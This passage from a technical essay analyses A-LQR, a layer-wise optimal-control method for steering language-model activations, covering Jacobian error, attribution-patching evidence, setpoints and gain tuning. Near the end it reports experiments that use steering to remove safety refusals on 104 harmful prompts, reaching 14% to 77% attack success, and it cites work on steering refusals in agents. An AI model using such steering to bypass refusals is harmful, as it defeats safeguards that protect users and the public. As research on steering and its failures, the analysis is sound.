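| 1 | 1 | 0.707 | 0.41 | 54% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.949 | 2.16 | 185% |

At t = 1, the predicted second coordinate is 41% too large. The relative error is higher, at 54%, because the Jacobian also misses the fall in the first coordinate from 1 to 0.707.

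Multiplying both x and the push by ten would leave the output unchanged, so the test scales its pushes by ‖z‖.

In a real block, the residual connection surrounds the normalisation. Adding this connection to the example gives x + x/‖x‖. The Jacobian then predicts a change of (0, 2t), and the identity matrix predicts (0, t). The Jacobian is far more accurate for small pushes, but the identity is more accurate once t exceeds √3, or about 1.7 times the activation's length.

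Something similar must happen in every block of this type. The branches receive only normalised vectors, so their outputs stay within a fixed bound however long the push is, and the residual connection carries the rest. The Jacobian instead predicts that the branches' response grows in proportion to the push. For a long enough push, the identity therefore predicts at least as well as the Jacobian, and usually better. The point where the two curves cross in a real model has to be measured, and it would be worth reporting for each layer, because past it the Jacobian predicts no better than the identity.

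### Attention and gated MLPs

Attention is hardest to approximate linearly when it is close to saturation, with nearly all the weight on one token. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens and the favoured one has a score 6 higher than the other. The softmax (the function that turns scores into weights) gives it a weight of 0.9975, where the slope is only about 0.0025. An intervention that closes the gap lowers the weight to 0.5, but the Jacobian predicts a drop of about 0.015 and so misses 97% of the effect. If the scores start out equal, the Jacobian instead overestimates the effect. For an intervention that opens a gap of 6, it predicts a weight of 2, even though weights cannot exceed 1.

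Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, encountered the first of these problems when they used gradients to estimate the importance of attention queries and keys. They fixed it by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for what comes after it. LQR can't do this because it needs a matrix for the whole layer.

A hidden unit in a gated MLP multiplies σ(g) by h, where g and h are linear functions of the normalised input. When g is well above zero, σ(g) is close to g, so the unit outputs roughly gh, which is quadratic in that input. If g and h are both 10 and a push raises each to 15, the output rises from 100 to 225, while the Jacobian predicts 200. When g is far below zero, the gate is closed, and both the output and its slope are close to zero. If a push takes g from −10 to 5, the gate opens and the output goes from about 0 to about 5h, while the Jacobian predicts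 almost no change.

The sign of the error gives a clue to its source. Large pushes through the normalisation make the Jacobian overestimate the effect, so a controller that relies on it will tend to steer too weakly. Opening gates and switching attention make the Jacobian underestimate the effect, so the controller will tend to overshoot. If the controller tracks feature strength, recording the signed error along the feature direction as well as e(t) would be useful.

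### What a finite L means

The quadratic bound needs a finite L_k, and a well-known result seems to cast doubt on whether one exists. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of the change in its output to the change in its input. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that standard dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. It also proposed a variant, based on distances between vectors, that does have one.

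The result does not rule out a finite L_k, because it concerns the size of the Jacobian, while L_k limits how fast the Jacobian changes. For example, x² has no Lipschitz constant on the whole number line, but its derivative 2x changes at a constant rate. Normalisation also keeps the inputs to attention inside a block from becoming arbitrarily large. If the block is twice continuously differentiable, its second derivatives are bounded on any closed and bounded region, so some finite L_k exists for any realistic range of activations. This smoothness assumption is weak, but an enormous L_k would make the bound nearly useless, so the bound's value depends on how large L_k is.

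Later work suggests that this size may depend on the number of tokens, n. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) proves that for inputs of bounded size, the local Lipschitz constant of attention grows no faster than √n. On real text in the early transformers BERT and GPT-2, it grew like n^¼, about a doubling for text sixteen times longer. On inputs constructed to be worst cases, it grew like √n.

These results don't prove that L_k behaves in a similar way, but if it does, a value measured on short prompts would be too small for long documents. The problem may be smaller for A-LQR because it moves only the last token, while these constants allow every token to move at once.

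Skifstad and colleagues estimate L_k at each layer as the largest value of 2‖r‖/‖δz‖² in their controlled runs, but this ratio depends on the size of the displacement. In the normalisation example it is 1.00 at t = 0.1, 0.83 at t = 1 and 0.48 at t = 3, so large displacements understate the curvature near the starting point. In the two-token attention example it is about 0.0025 for tiny displacements and 0.027 for the displacement that closes the gap, eleven times as much. An estimate of L_k is therefore reliable only for displacements like those in the sample, and it should be reported with their range.

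### Gradient predictions of real interventions

Interpretability researchers have been comparing first-order predictions with real interventions for years, though not for control. In activation patching, they run a model on one prompt, replace the activation of one component, such as an attention head, with its value from a contrasting prompt, and measure how much an output score changes. Doing this for every component takes a lot of computation. Attribution patching approximates the change by multiplying the gradient of the score by the difference between the two activations. This is a first-order prediction, like one made with a Jacobian.

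Unlike the test above, this one follows the effect through all the remaining layers rather than one, and it gives a single number rather than a vector. But the pushes have realistic sizes, because they are differences between activations that the model produced.

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), Syed, Rager and Conmy found attribution patching useful for locating important connections, but its scores agreed only weakly with those from activation patching (R² = 0.27). The line of best fit had a slope of 0.53, from which they concluded that gradients overstate effects about twofold. That may be too strong, since noise in the predictions would also flatten the slope. But they did trace one badly wrong estimate in detail, and in that case the effect levelled off between the two activations, so the gradient at the start was too steep.

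*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) is the most thorough recent test. It covers 14 combinations of model and task, with models from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-9B. For each combination, Zhang and Wang took the five components with the largest true effects and divided the mean absolute error of the estimates by the range of the true effects. They also tried two corrections. One adds the second-order term, ½δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. The other splits the push into five steps and recomputes the gradient and the second-order term at each step.

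| Task | Models | Gradient alone | With second-order term | Second-order, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying an indirect object (names swapped) | 5 | 15–22% | 6–47% | 3–18% |
| Producing a greater number (one token replaced at random) | 4 | 7–44% | 1–34% | 7–23% (3 models) |
| Completing a fact (one token replaced at random) | 5 | 42–69% | 36–66% | 32–64% |

First-order predictions at realistic sizes range from quite good to nearly useless, and the task seems to matter at least as much as the model. The 47% in the first row comes from Pythia-410M, where adding the second-order term raised the error from 22% to 47% and only the five-step version brought it below 22%. The push there is so large that the curvature at its start is a bad guide to the rest of the path. A quadratic bound with a locally measured L would be just as misleading.

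The factual row is odd because ten gradient steps along the path on Gemma-2-2B still left an error of 41%, compared with 52% for the gradient alone. Adding up the gradient over many small steps integrates the derivative, so the total must approach the true effect. Either the response changes very abruptly somewhere along the path, or part of the error comes from something other than curvature, so these figures can't safely be read as pure remainders.

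Zhang and Wang also found that the second derivative through the whole network was between 2 and 66 times as large as that of the patched component's own activation function, and that the two were practically uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Most of the error therefore arises in the later layers. Each of A-LQR's Jacobians covers only one layer, so the remainder at each step could be much smaller than these errors. But A-LQR's gains depend on products of Jacobians over all later layers, and linear predictions over many layers were inaccurate in these experiments.

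They also tested how reliable a smoothness constant is when it is estimated from samples. They used three points along each push to estimate how fast the second derivatives change, then checked whether the resulting bound on the cubic error held. It failed in 5% of cases in Gemma-2-2B and 18% in GPT-2, even though the estimates came from the same paths the bounds were meant to cover.

First-order errors are also systematic. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that many components' errors have the same sign on a single prompt, and that each component tends to be wrong in a similar way across a task's prompts. In their GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the error. On Gemma-2-9B, they measured a small sample of true effects on a prompt and shifted the remaining estimates by the sample's median error. This lowered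 the total error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computation to measure more effects. On factual completion, corrections learned from earlier prompts cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79%.

Averaging over prompts would therefore not remove the remainder from a controller's predictions, because errors that share a sign don't cancel. But one could calibrate for it by measuring the true response to pushes of different sizes. A-LQR always steers a given layer along the same direction, K_kv_k, so a few dozen measurements per layer might be enough to fit the response as a function of the size of the push. Nobody appears to have tried this, and it would only work if the errors of whole layers recur across prompts as reliably as those of single components.

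### Proportional responses and plateaus

Some experiments on whole layers look more favourable to the linear model. *Chaos in reason* perturbed the activation of a single token and followed the disturbance through complete layers. In the middle of the network, the size of the disturbance was proportional to the size of the initial perturbation raised to the power 0.993 ± 0.007. In a linear system, the exponent would be exactly 1.

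An exponent of 1 shows only that the size of the response grows in proportion to the push. The response can still change direction in a way the Jacobian doesn't predict. For example, if a push of size t produces the response t(cos t, sin t), the response has length t, so the exponent is 1. But the derivative at zero points along the first axis, and by t = 1 the response has turned 57 degrees away from it, so the linear prediction is off by 96% of the response's length.

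*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* reports that in five of seven open model families, each layer's contribution tends to cancel part of the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 between neighbouring contributions. The strength of this correction also varied roughly linearly with the strength of the earlier contribution. A controller that uses the next layer's Jacobian could compensate for such a correction, which is a reason to use Jacobians. However, the finding concerns directions in which layers normally write, and a steering vector may lie outside them.

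*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) perturbed a model's weights instead of its activations and compared the change in its output scores with the first-order prediction. The agreement got worse as the perturbation grew.

Janiak and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, gradually moved the activation just after the first layer from one prompt's value to another's and measured the model's output, many layers later. The output hardly changed for most of the way, then changed abruptly. Untrained models did not have these flat regions, and the edges between regions became sharper with training and with model size. A path between two prompts usually crossed a single edge, while hundreds or thousands of individual gates switched along the way, so an edge is not simply a place where one gate opens.

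On a plateau, the combined Jacobian of the later layers is small, and it correctly predicts that a small push will have little effect. But it gives no information about the plateau's edge. A controller that relied on it would compute a very large push, which might move the activation far past the edge.

In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) measured the shape of these edges in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They rotated an activation at an early layer (layer 2 by default) towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, and recorded how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved. They defined the edge as the angle at which this movement passed a threshold. They repeated the measurement for mixtures of two directions and fitted an exponent p to the resulting boundary.

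If the response were linear, its squared length would be a quadratic function of the push, and the boundary would be an ellipse, with p equal to 2. Random directions gave a p of about 2, but differences of means between contrasting prompts, which A-LQR uses as its feature directions, gave about 2.3. One pair, wealth and gender in Gemma-2-9B, gave 2.40. The departure from linearity therefore appears in the kind of direction that people steer along, and a test with random pushes would not have detected it.

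The departure from linearity is modest, though. With p between 2.3 and 2.4, an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs a push about 5% or 6% larger than a linear model would predict. For a single pair, a linear response whose two effects partly cancel could produce the same result, but that's a less likely explanation for a similar exponent in all six models. And p describes only the outline of the plateau, not how abruptly the response rises at the edge, which is probably more important for control.

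These findings are consistent with the exponent of 0.993 if the response is proportional but weak on the plateau and accelerates past its edge. Plateaus are also more pronounced when more layers separate the push from the measurement, so they are stronger evidence against long products of Jacobians than against the Jacobian of a single layer. A controller that remeasures the activation at every layer is less affected by them than one that plans the whole path in advance.

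### Steering vectors taken from the Jacobian

Methods that use Jacobians to find steering vectors also provide indirect evidence. MELBO, an earlier method, searches for a vector of fixed length that, when added at an early layer, changes the activations at a later layer as much as possible. It runs this search through the full nonlinear network. Power Steering, which Ayyub and Strand present in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, solves the linearised version of the problem. If J is the Jacobian from the early layer to the later one, the unit vector v that maximises ‖Jv‖ is J's top right singular vector.

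The top singular vector of J can be found without computing J itself. The method starts with a random vector, multiplies it by J and then by Jᵀ, rescales it to length 1, and repeats. Each round strengthens the component along the top singular vector relative to the others. Power Steering does this for several vectors at once and needs the equivalent of about 15 forward passes for each pair of layers, so covering every pair in a model is feasible.

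Ayyub and Strand compared two layer-to-layer methods, Power Steering and MELBO, with Contrastive Activation Addition, a difference-of-means method. They tested all three on Qwen3-14B, using seven of Anthropic's evaluations of advanced AI risks. Power Steering and MELBO both steered more strongly than Contrastive Activation Addition and transferred better between evaluations. Power Steering was close to MELBO when judged by the scores the model gave to possible first tokens, but MELBO had a modest advantage when another language model judged complete sampled answers.

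This is decent evidence that directions in which the network is sensitive to tiny pushes are still effective at the sizes people use for steering. If the derivative at zero were unrelated to the response to large pushes, the nonlinear search should have done clearly better.

When a direction chosen with the Jacobian works well, that is much weaker evidence that the Jacobian predicts the size of the effect than that it ranks directions correctly. Suppose the true change at the later layer had length tanh(c‖Jv‖) for a push of length c along v. Because tanh levels off at 1, the linear prediction could be wrong by any factor, but the best direction would still be the one that maximises ‖Jv‖. Choosing a direction only requires a correct ranking, but LQR also sets how hard to push at each layer, which requires accurate predictions of the effect's size.

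Another weakness of the comparison as a test of linearity is that MELBO might not have found the best vector. Its search can stop at a local optimum, in which case a tie may result as much from the limits of the search as from the linearity of the network. Similar scores could also come from quite different vectors, since there may be many ways to push a model towards the same answer.

For a Power Steering vector v added at scale c, the Jacobian J predicts a change of cJv at the later layer. If the same experiment also recorded the actual change as c increases, alongside the effect on behaviour, it would show whether the vectors steer the model while the prediction still holds or only after it has failed.

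## Setting the target and computing the gains

LQR needs a linear model of the system, a target and a set of costs. In A-LQR, the layer Jacobians are the model, the target comes from two sets of example prompts, and the user chooses the costs, so far by trial and error. All of this happens before the controller steers any new prompts.

### From two sets of prompts to a setpoint

Skifstad and colleagues start with a set of prompts D₊ that shows the wanted behaviour and a set D₋ that shows the opposite. For toxicity, they take both sets from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset. D₊ holds the harmless prompts whose mean activations form the nominal trajectory, and D₋ holds prompts with a toxicity score of at least 0.8. For truthfulness, they pair questions with true answers in D₊ and with false answers in D₋. For a concept such as "dog", D₊ contains sentences that represent the concept and D₋ contains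 unrelated ones.

At each layer, the difference between the average last-token activations of the two sets, z_{k,+} and z_{k,−}, gives the feature direction v_k and the gap μ_k:

$$e_k = z_{k,+} - z_{k,-}, \qquad \mu_k = \|e_k\|, \qquad v_k = e_k/\mu_k.$$

The feature strength of an activation z_k is the dot product v_kᵀz_k, and the setpoint is the strength that the controller aims for:

$$\beta^*_k = \lambda\,\mu_k.$$

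The user picks one number λ for all layers. The factor μ_k adapts the target to each layer, because the sizes of the activations and the gap vary a lot from layer to layer.

The shortfall is α_k = β*_k − v_kᵀz_k. The target state is z_k + α_kv_k, whose dot product with v_k equals the setpoint β*_k. No shorter change reaches the setpoint, because any component perpendicular to v_k would add length without affecting the dot product.

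Suppose the averages of D₊ and D₋ at some layer are (1, 5) and (1, 2). Then v = (0, 1) and μ = 3, so λ = 1 gives a setpoint of 3. An activation of (2, 1) has a shortfall of 2, so its target state is (2, 3).

In this example, λ = 1 does not put the setpoint at 5, the average strength of the wanted prompts, because μ_k is the distance between the two averages, while feature strength is measured from zero. If the unwanted prompts have an average strength of b_k, the wanted ones have b_k + μ_k, and the setpoint matches this only if λ = 1 + b_k/μ_k. That ratio can differ between layers, so the same λ may put the setpoint above the wanted average at one layer and below it at another. If b_k is large, the setpoint could even lie below both averages, and the controller would push towards the unwanted behaviour. This probably isn't common in practice, since toxicity already falls at λ = 0.5. Using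 b_k + λμ_k as the setpoint would be an easy way to avoid the problem, because λ = 0 would then give the unwanted average and λ = 1 the wanted average at every layer.

The controller also reduces strengths that are above the setpoint. In the example, a harmless prompt with a strength of 5 has a shortfall of −2, so the controller would push its activations towards the toxic side. Setting negative shortfalls to zero would prevent this, but the published control law doesn't do so.

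### The cost and the backward recursion

LQR chooses the steering vectors that minimise

$$J = \sum_{k=1}^{T-1}\left(u_k^\top R\,u_k + \delta z_k^\top Q\,\delta z_k\right) + \delta z_T^\top Q_T\,\delta z_T, \qquad \delta z_{k+1} = A_k\,\delta z_k + u_k.$$

The matrix Q sets the penalty for deviating from the target at each step before the last, Q_T sets the penalty for deviating at the last step, and R sets the penalty for steering. The LQR matrix B, which describes how the control enters the system, is the identity here because steering adds u_k directly to the activation.

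The solution works backwards from the last layer. Let S_k be the matrix for which δzᵀS_kδz is the lowest cost still achievable if the deviation at layer k is δz. At the end there is nothing left to steer, so S_T = Q_T. One layer earlier, the best u_k minimises the cost of steering plus the cost of the deviation it leaves:

$$u_k^\top R\,u_k + (A_k\delta z_k + u_k)^\top S_{k+1}\,(A_k\delta z_k + u_k).$$

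Setting the derivative to zero gives u_k = −K_kδz_k, with the gain

$$K_k = (S_{k+1} + R)^{-1} S_{k+1} A_k.$$

Putting this control back into the cost gives the matrix for the layer before:

$$S_k = Q + A_k^\top\left[S_{k+1} - S_{k+1}(S_{k+1}+R)^{-1}S_{k+1}\right]A_k.$$

This is the Riccati recursion. It contains neither the activations nor the setpoint, so the same gains can be used for every prompt and every λ.

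For the deviation, Skifstad and colleagues use the distance from the target state, which is −α_kv_k. The control law is then

$$u_k = (\beta^*_k - v_k^\top z_k)\,K_k v_k.$$

At each layer, the controller measures the feature strength, subtracts it from the setpoint, and adds that multiple of K_kv_k.

### A two-step example

Take two layers with the same Jacobian, set all the cost matrices to the identity, and keep v = (0, 1) throughout:

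$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Half of the second number leaks into the first at each layer, and nothing leaks into the second, which is the feature.

The recursion starts with S₃ = I. This gives K₂ = (I + I)⁻¹A = ½A, so K₂v = (0.25, 0.5). The next matrix is

$$S_2 = I + \tfrac{1}{2}A^\top A = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 1.625 \end{pmatrix},$$

and K₁v = (S₂ + I)⁻¹S₂Av ≈ (0.337, 0.635). These vectors point about 27° and 28° away from v.

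Now suppose each layer just multiplies the activation by A, with a starting activation of (2, 1) and a setpoint of 3. The shortfall is 2, so the first steering vector is about (0.67, 1.27), and the feature strength rises from 1 to 2.27. The remaining shortfall of 0.73 gives a second steering vector of (0.18, 0.37), and the strength ends at 2.63. It doesn't reach 3 because the penalty on steering makes it optimal to leave part of the error.

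### What the control law implies

Several consequences of the control law aren't in Skifstad and colleagues' paper but follow from it by simple algebra.

For a given concept, K_kv_k is a fixed vector at each layer. Steering adds a multiple of this vector, and the measured activation affects only the multiple. Two activations with the same feature strength therefore receive the same correction, even if they differ in other ways. The Jacobians affect steering only by setting the direction and length of K_kv_k.

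The gain matrices therefore aren't needed at run time. One can multiply K_k by v_k in advance and store the result with v_k. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, these vectors take up about 1 megabyte, compared with 2 gigabytes for the matrices. One could probably avoid computing the matrices at all, since K_kv_k is the first steering vector of the optimal plan for a starting deviation of −v_k. An iterative solver can find that plan using only products of Jacobians and vectors, although it might need many iterations.

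If A_k, Q, Q_T and R were all multiples of the identity, S_k and K_k would be too. The control would then be a scalar multiple of α_kv_k, which is proportional control along the feature direction. So A-LQR differs from this simpler controller only to the extent that K_kv_k differs in direction from v_k, or that its length varies between layers in a way that hand-tuned gains would not.

Where K_kv_k points depends mostly on the current layer. The formula for the gain gives

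$$K_k v_k = F_{k+1}\,(A_k v_k), \qquad F_{k+1} = (S_{k+1}+R)^{-1}S_{k+1}.$$

A_kv_k is what a small push along v_k before the layer would become after it. Later layers enter only through F_{k+1}. Suppose Q = qI and R = rI, and Q_T is at least as large as Q. Then F_{k+1} multiplies each of its principal directions by a factor between q/(q+r) and 1, and a matrix of this kind can't turn a vector by more than an angle θ with

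$$\sin\theta = \frac{r}{r+2q}.$$

When q = r, the limit is about 19°. In the example, Av is 27° from v, and the later layer turns K₁v by only about another 1°.

Reversing the leak, so that half of the first number flows into the second, isolates the effect of accounting for the later layer. Av = v, so any tilt of K₁v away from v must come from that layer. K₁v becomes (0.038, 0.596), which is less than 4° from v. The controller pushes the first number slightly because doing so raises the feature one layer later.

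The horizon is this short because the controller can intervene after every layer. It can cancel a deviation completely at the next step, so the future cost of a deviation is never more than the cost of cancelling it there, which depends on the next layer's Jacobian but not on later ones. Planning ahead matters much more when the control reaches only part of the state or acts only at some steps. A version of A-LQR that steered at only three or four layers would depend more on products of Jacobians, and so would benefit more from accurate Jacobians.

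There is also a connection between A_kv_k and the next layer's feature direction. Suppose layer k really were linear, with the same Jacobian and the same constant term for all prompts in both sets. The difference between the averages would then pass through the layer like any other vector, so e_{k+1} = A_ke_k, and

$$A_k v_k = \frac{\mu_{k+1}}{\mu_k}\,v_{k+1}.$$

The assumption that justifies reusing one Jacobian therefore also implies that A_kv_k points along v_{k+1}, which one can compute from the average activations without any Jacobian. The Jacobians of later layers would still contribute through F_{k+1}, within the limit on the angle above.

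One can check this in a real model by measuring the cosine between A_kv_k and v_{k+1} at each layer. A cosine near 1 would mean that A-LQR nearly amounts to feedback along the next layer's difference of means, unless r is much larger than q. A low cosine would mean that the Jacobian contributes something beyond the difference of means, but also that the shared linear model fails to predict how the layer carries the feature. The most likely causes of that failure are curvature and attention to different earlier tokens, which adds a different constant for each prompt. The two-step example belongs to this second case, because v stays at (0, 1) although the layer sends it to a multiple of (0.45, 0.89).

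*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* also makes steering vectors by passing a vector through a Jacobian. The method multiplies the "detached" Jacobian for a phrase such as "The Golden Gate" by the scaled embeddings of a new prompt, then adds the result to an intermediate activation. Like the gains in A-LQR, this Jacobian needs computing only once per concept. However, the method has no setpoint or measured error, so the user has to find the right steering strength by hand.

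### Why the result is only approximately optimal

The recursion finds the best controller for the linear model, which omits the remainder and the residual of the averaged trajectory. Even if every layer were exactly linear, A-LQR would still fall short of the optimum, because the error it measures differs from the deviation its linear model describes.

The Jacobians describe how deviations from the average harmless activation pass through the layers. The control law instead uses the deviation from z_k + α_kv_k, a target recomputed at each layer from the current activation. LQR assumes that a state on target stays on target without steering. In the example, the layer would send the first target, (2, 3), to (3.5, 3), but the next target is about (3.17, 3) because the controller computes it from the activation that actually arrived.

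The standard way to follow a path z*_k that the system would not take by itself is to add a planned control to the feedback:

$$\bar u_k = z^*_{k+1} - \phi_k(z^*_k).$$

A-LQR sets ū_k to zero, so a feature can lag behind a rising setpoint. If the layers leave the feature unchanged while the setpoint rises by 1 per layer, and q = r, the gain settles at about 0.62 far from the last layer. The shortfall then settles at 1/0.62, or about 1.6, because each correction only makes up for the latest rise. Making the setpoint proportional to μ_k should reduce this lag, because a layer that widens the gap between the two prompt sets often amplifies the feature too. It won't remove the lag where most of the widening comes from attention to earlier tokens.

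*Activation Steering of Video Generation Models via Reduced-Order Linear Optimal Control* notes that the same controller can follow any reference path, including the moving target. A fixed path, such as the activations of one successful run, would remove the mismatch, but it would also pull the activation towards that run in every respect, not only in the feature.

The costs have a similar problem. If Q is a multiple of the identity, the recursion penalises deviations in all d directions, although the aim concerns only one. In the example, this is the only reason the steering vectors deviate from v. Under the linear model that the recursion uses, the missing feature strength would also make the first number too low, so the steering vectors include a correction for that.

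If Q and Q_T were vvᵀ instead, the cost would count only the squared error in feature strength. The vectors would then be (0, 0.6) and (0, 0.5), exactly along v. This table compares the two controllers on the same starting activation:

| Cost matrices Q and Q_T | Final feature strength | Sum of squared steering | Sum of squared feature errors after steering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 2.63 | 2.23 | 0.67 | 2.90 |
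| vvᵀ | 2.60 | 1.60 | 0.80 | 2.40 |

The identity version gets slightly closer to the setpoint but uses about 40% more effort, so "optimal" and "minimal intervention" depend on what the cost includes. One argument for the identity is that the numbers that normally change along with a feature may also need to change during steering, or the activation may end up in a combination that the model never produces. Comparing these two kinds of cost matrix would show whether that matters more than the extra effort.

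With feature-only costs, the optimal controller would generally respond to the whole activation, not only to its feature strength, because other parts of the activation can affect the feature in later layers. It would need to store more than one vector per layer, but not a full matrix. Each later layer adds one direction to S_k, so a gain for a 32-layer model would have a rank of at most about 32.

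### Choosing λ, Q, R and Q_T

Multiplying Q, Q_T and R by the same number changes neither the gains nor the steering. If Q = qI, Q_T = q_T I and R = rI, only the ratios q/r and q_T/r matter, which leaves three numbers to tune, the two ratios and λ.

The next table shows the effect of q/r for a layer that is far from the end of the network and passes the feature through unchanged. The last column gives the limit, from the formula above, on the angle between K_kv_k and A_kv_k.

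| q/r | Gain | Error left after one layer | Largest angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 73% | 56° |
| 1 | 0.62 | 38% | 19° |
| 3 | 0.79 | 21% | 8° |
| 10 | 0.92 | 8% | 3° |

Raising Q makes the controller correct errors faster, but it also reduces how much the later Jacobians can affect the direction. In the limit, K_k becomes A_k. Looking ahead could therefore matter most when steering is gentlest. Skifstad and colleagues don't list the values of Q, R and Q_T they chose, so it's unclear which of these cases their results represent.

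Skifstad and colleagues do report parameter sweeps for toxicity. Raising λ lowered both the share of toxic outputs and Dist-1, the share of distinct words in the output. Raising Q lowered toxicity at every λ, down to zero at λ = 2.5, but Dist-1 soon fell so far that the text became incoherent. They describe many of the settings they tried as impractical for this reason. Raising Q_T also lowered toxicity and Dist-1, but by less.

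The weaker effect of Q_T follows from the recursion, in which Q_T mainly changes the gains at the last layer or two. For a feature that passes through unchanged and q = r, raising q_T from r to 10r raises the gain at the last steering step from 0.5 to 0.91. The gain rises only from 0.60 to 0.66 one step earlier, and from 0.615 to 0.624 two steps earlier.

λ and Q can partly substitute for each other. Raising either one increases the push, and a sweep over either moves along a similar trade-off between toxicity and text quality. But a larger λ moves the point at which the controller stops pushing, while a larger Q moves the activation closer to the same point. If the text becomes incoherent because the final feature strength is too high, lowering λ should help more. If it becomes incoherent because single pushes are large enough for the Jacobian approximation to fail, lowering Q should help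 more, since that spreads the correction over more layers.

Skifstad and colleagues recommend choosing Q, R and Q_T to give good results across all reasonable values of λ, so that λ still controls the strength. They list sensitivity to these choices as a limitation and call for automatic tuning. Their sweeps used a temperature of 0.7 and no repetition penalty, whereas the main experiments used a temperature of 1 and a repetition penalty. The trends probably carry over, but the value at which text breaks down may not.

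In the video study, raising Q from I to 3I also made red more and more prominent in videos steered towards it. The study suggests adjusting the costs automatically, using feedback from a detector of the unwanted content.

The same value of λ can affect different concepts to different degrees. When Skifstad and colleagues steered a model towards football and church at once with λ = 1 for both, 61% of the outputs concerned football and 18% concerned church. Their method for several concepts computes each concept's shortfall separately and tracks them in parallel, which is exact only if the feature directions are perpendicular. If two directions have a cosine of 0.5 and each feature's strength is 1 below its target, adding both vectors raises each strength by 1.5. Solving for both coefficients together would avoid the overshoot.

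### Using a strength on other kinds of text

Skifstad and colleagues tested one such change of text. They computed feature directions from RealToxicityPrompts and steered models on comments from Jigsaw, another toxicity dataset. Toxic outputs fell about as much as on the original data or more, and for Llama-3-8B they fell from 7.2% to 0.2%. The researchers also reused the costs tuned for toxicity when steering for truthfulness and for concepts. These results are encouraging, but the Jigsaw test covers the same behaviour in fairly similar text, and without a sweep over λ it doesn't show whether the best strength stayed the same.

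A larger change of setting can shift the best strength in either direction. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, steered six models in ordinary chat and in an agent scaffold, where the model works through several turns with tool descriptions and outputs. Pinto added a fixed vector to induce or suppress refusals. For each model, Pinto raised the strength in steps and estimated the strength that gave half the maximum effect.

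In Llama-3.1-8B, this half-effect strength rose from 4.8 in chat to 5.9 in the agent setting. In Gemma-3-12B, it fell to 62% of its chat value. It also fell in Qwen2.5-7B, for both inducing and suppressing refusals, and in OLMo-2-7B for suppressing them, while Qwen2.5-3B showed no clear change. A strength that works in chat can therefore be too weak or too strong in the agent setting, depending on the model. Pinto's preregistered rule for predicting the shift failed on new models, so for now it seems necessary to measure the shift directly.

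Measuring at a single strength isn't enough. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect in the agent setting was between 0.07 and 1.11 times the effect in chat, depending on the steering strength. For inducing refusals in Qwen2.5-7B, the ratio ranged from 10 down to 0.8. Someone who tested only one strength could conclude that the same model responds either more or less to steering as an agent than in chat. These results come from one independent researcher, Pinto, who tested a handful of models and excluded two further cases, including one in which the agent's output had become incoherent. But testing a single strength can mislead as long as the agent and chat response curves differ in shape or position.

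Feedback should remove part of this problem for A-LQR. If the new text starts with a lower feature strength, the shortfall is larger and the controller applies a larger correction without any change to λ. Feedback can't correct for a change in how much behaviour a given feature strength produces. Pinto found that neither the size of the activations nor their baseline alignment, presumably with the steering direction, explained the shifts. This suggests that some of the shifts would remain under feedback.

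To find out, one could sweep λ in both settings and record the feature strength at each layer alongside the behaviour. If the strengths match but the behaviour differs, the setpoint needs recalibrating for the new text. If the strengths differ, the controller is failing to track its setpoint, and the gains or the linear model used to compute them need checking.

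## Running the feedback and checking its guarantee

At each layer, A-LQR adds the fixed vector K_kv_k multiplied by the measured shortfall α_k. Skifstad and colleagues prove a bound on how far the activations can stray under feedback, which they say enables formal guarantees on steering performance. The theorem holds for a controller that feeds back the whole activation, but A-LQR feeds back a single number.

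### What feedback can correct

Suppose a layer lowers the feature strength by 1 more than the linear model predicts. An open-loop method still adds the same vector, so the whole error carries on to later layers. A-LQR measures a shortfall that is larger by 1 and adds more of K_kv_k. If the following layers pass the feature through unchanged and the penalties q and r are equal, 38% of the error remains after one correction, 15% after two and 6% after three. This holds whether the error comes from curvature, a Jacobian borrowed from another prompt or an unusual input, because each changes the measured strength, which the controller responds to.

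The controller computes u_k from the activation entering layer k and applies it to the layer's output. It therefore can't respond to an error introduced in layer k until the next layer, and it can't respond at all to an error introduced in the last layer.

### What feedback can't correct

The controller doesn't react to errors perpendicular to v_k, since they leave the measured strength unchanged.

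It also can't detect that v_k is the wrong direction. Suppose the controller uses v = (0, 1) with a setpoint of 3, but the behaviour depends on the strength along (0.8, 0.6). The controller measures a shortfall of zero for both (2, 3) and (−2, 3), yet the strengths of these activations along the true direction are 3.4 and 0.2.

Something like this may have happened when Skifstad and colleagues used A-LQR on 104 prompts to make models answer harmful requests. On the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B, refusals fell from 100% to zero, but a classifier counted only 14% of the answers as successful attacks. Often the model neither refused nor did what the prompt asked. Skifstad and colleagues suggest that the model represents "not refusing" and "complying" in related but different ways. If so, the controller was steering towards "not refusing" when the experimenters wanted the model to comply.

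A third limit is that steering at the last position can't change the earlier tokens of the prompt. If an earlier token keeps adding the unwanted feature to the last position along v_k, the controller can correct for this each time, but one layer late. If the token affects the answer through other directions, the controller measures no error.

Skifstad and colleagues also tried a variant that applies the same gains at every token position. It raised the attack success rate on Gemma-2-9B from 14% to 77%, and by 6 to 28 percentage points on four other models. This suggests that earlier tokens carry part of the effect, but the variant also intervenes far more, which could also explain the increase. For toxicity and truthfulness, steering all positions improved results only marginally.

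### The theorem in three steps

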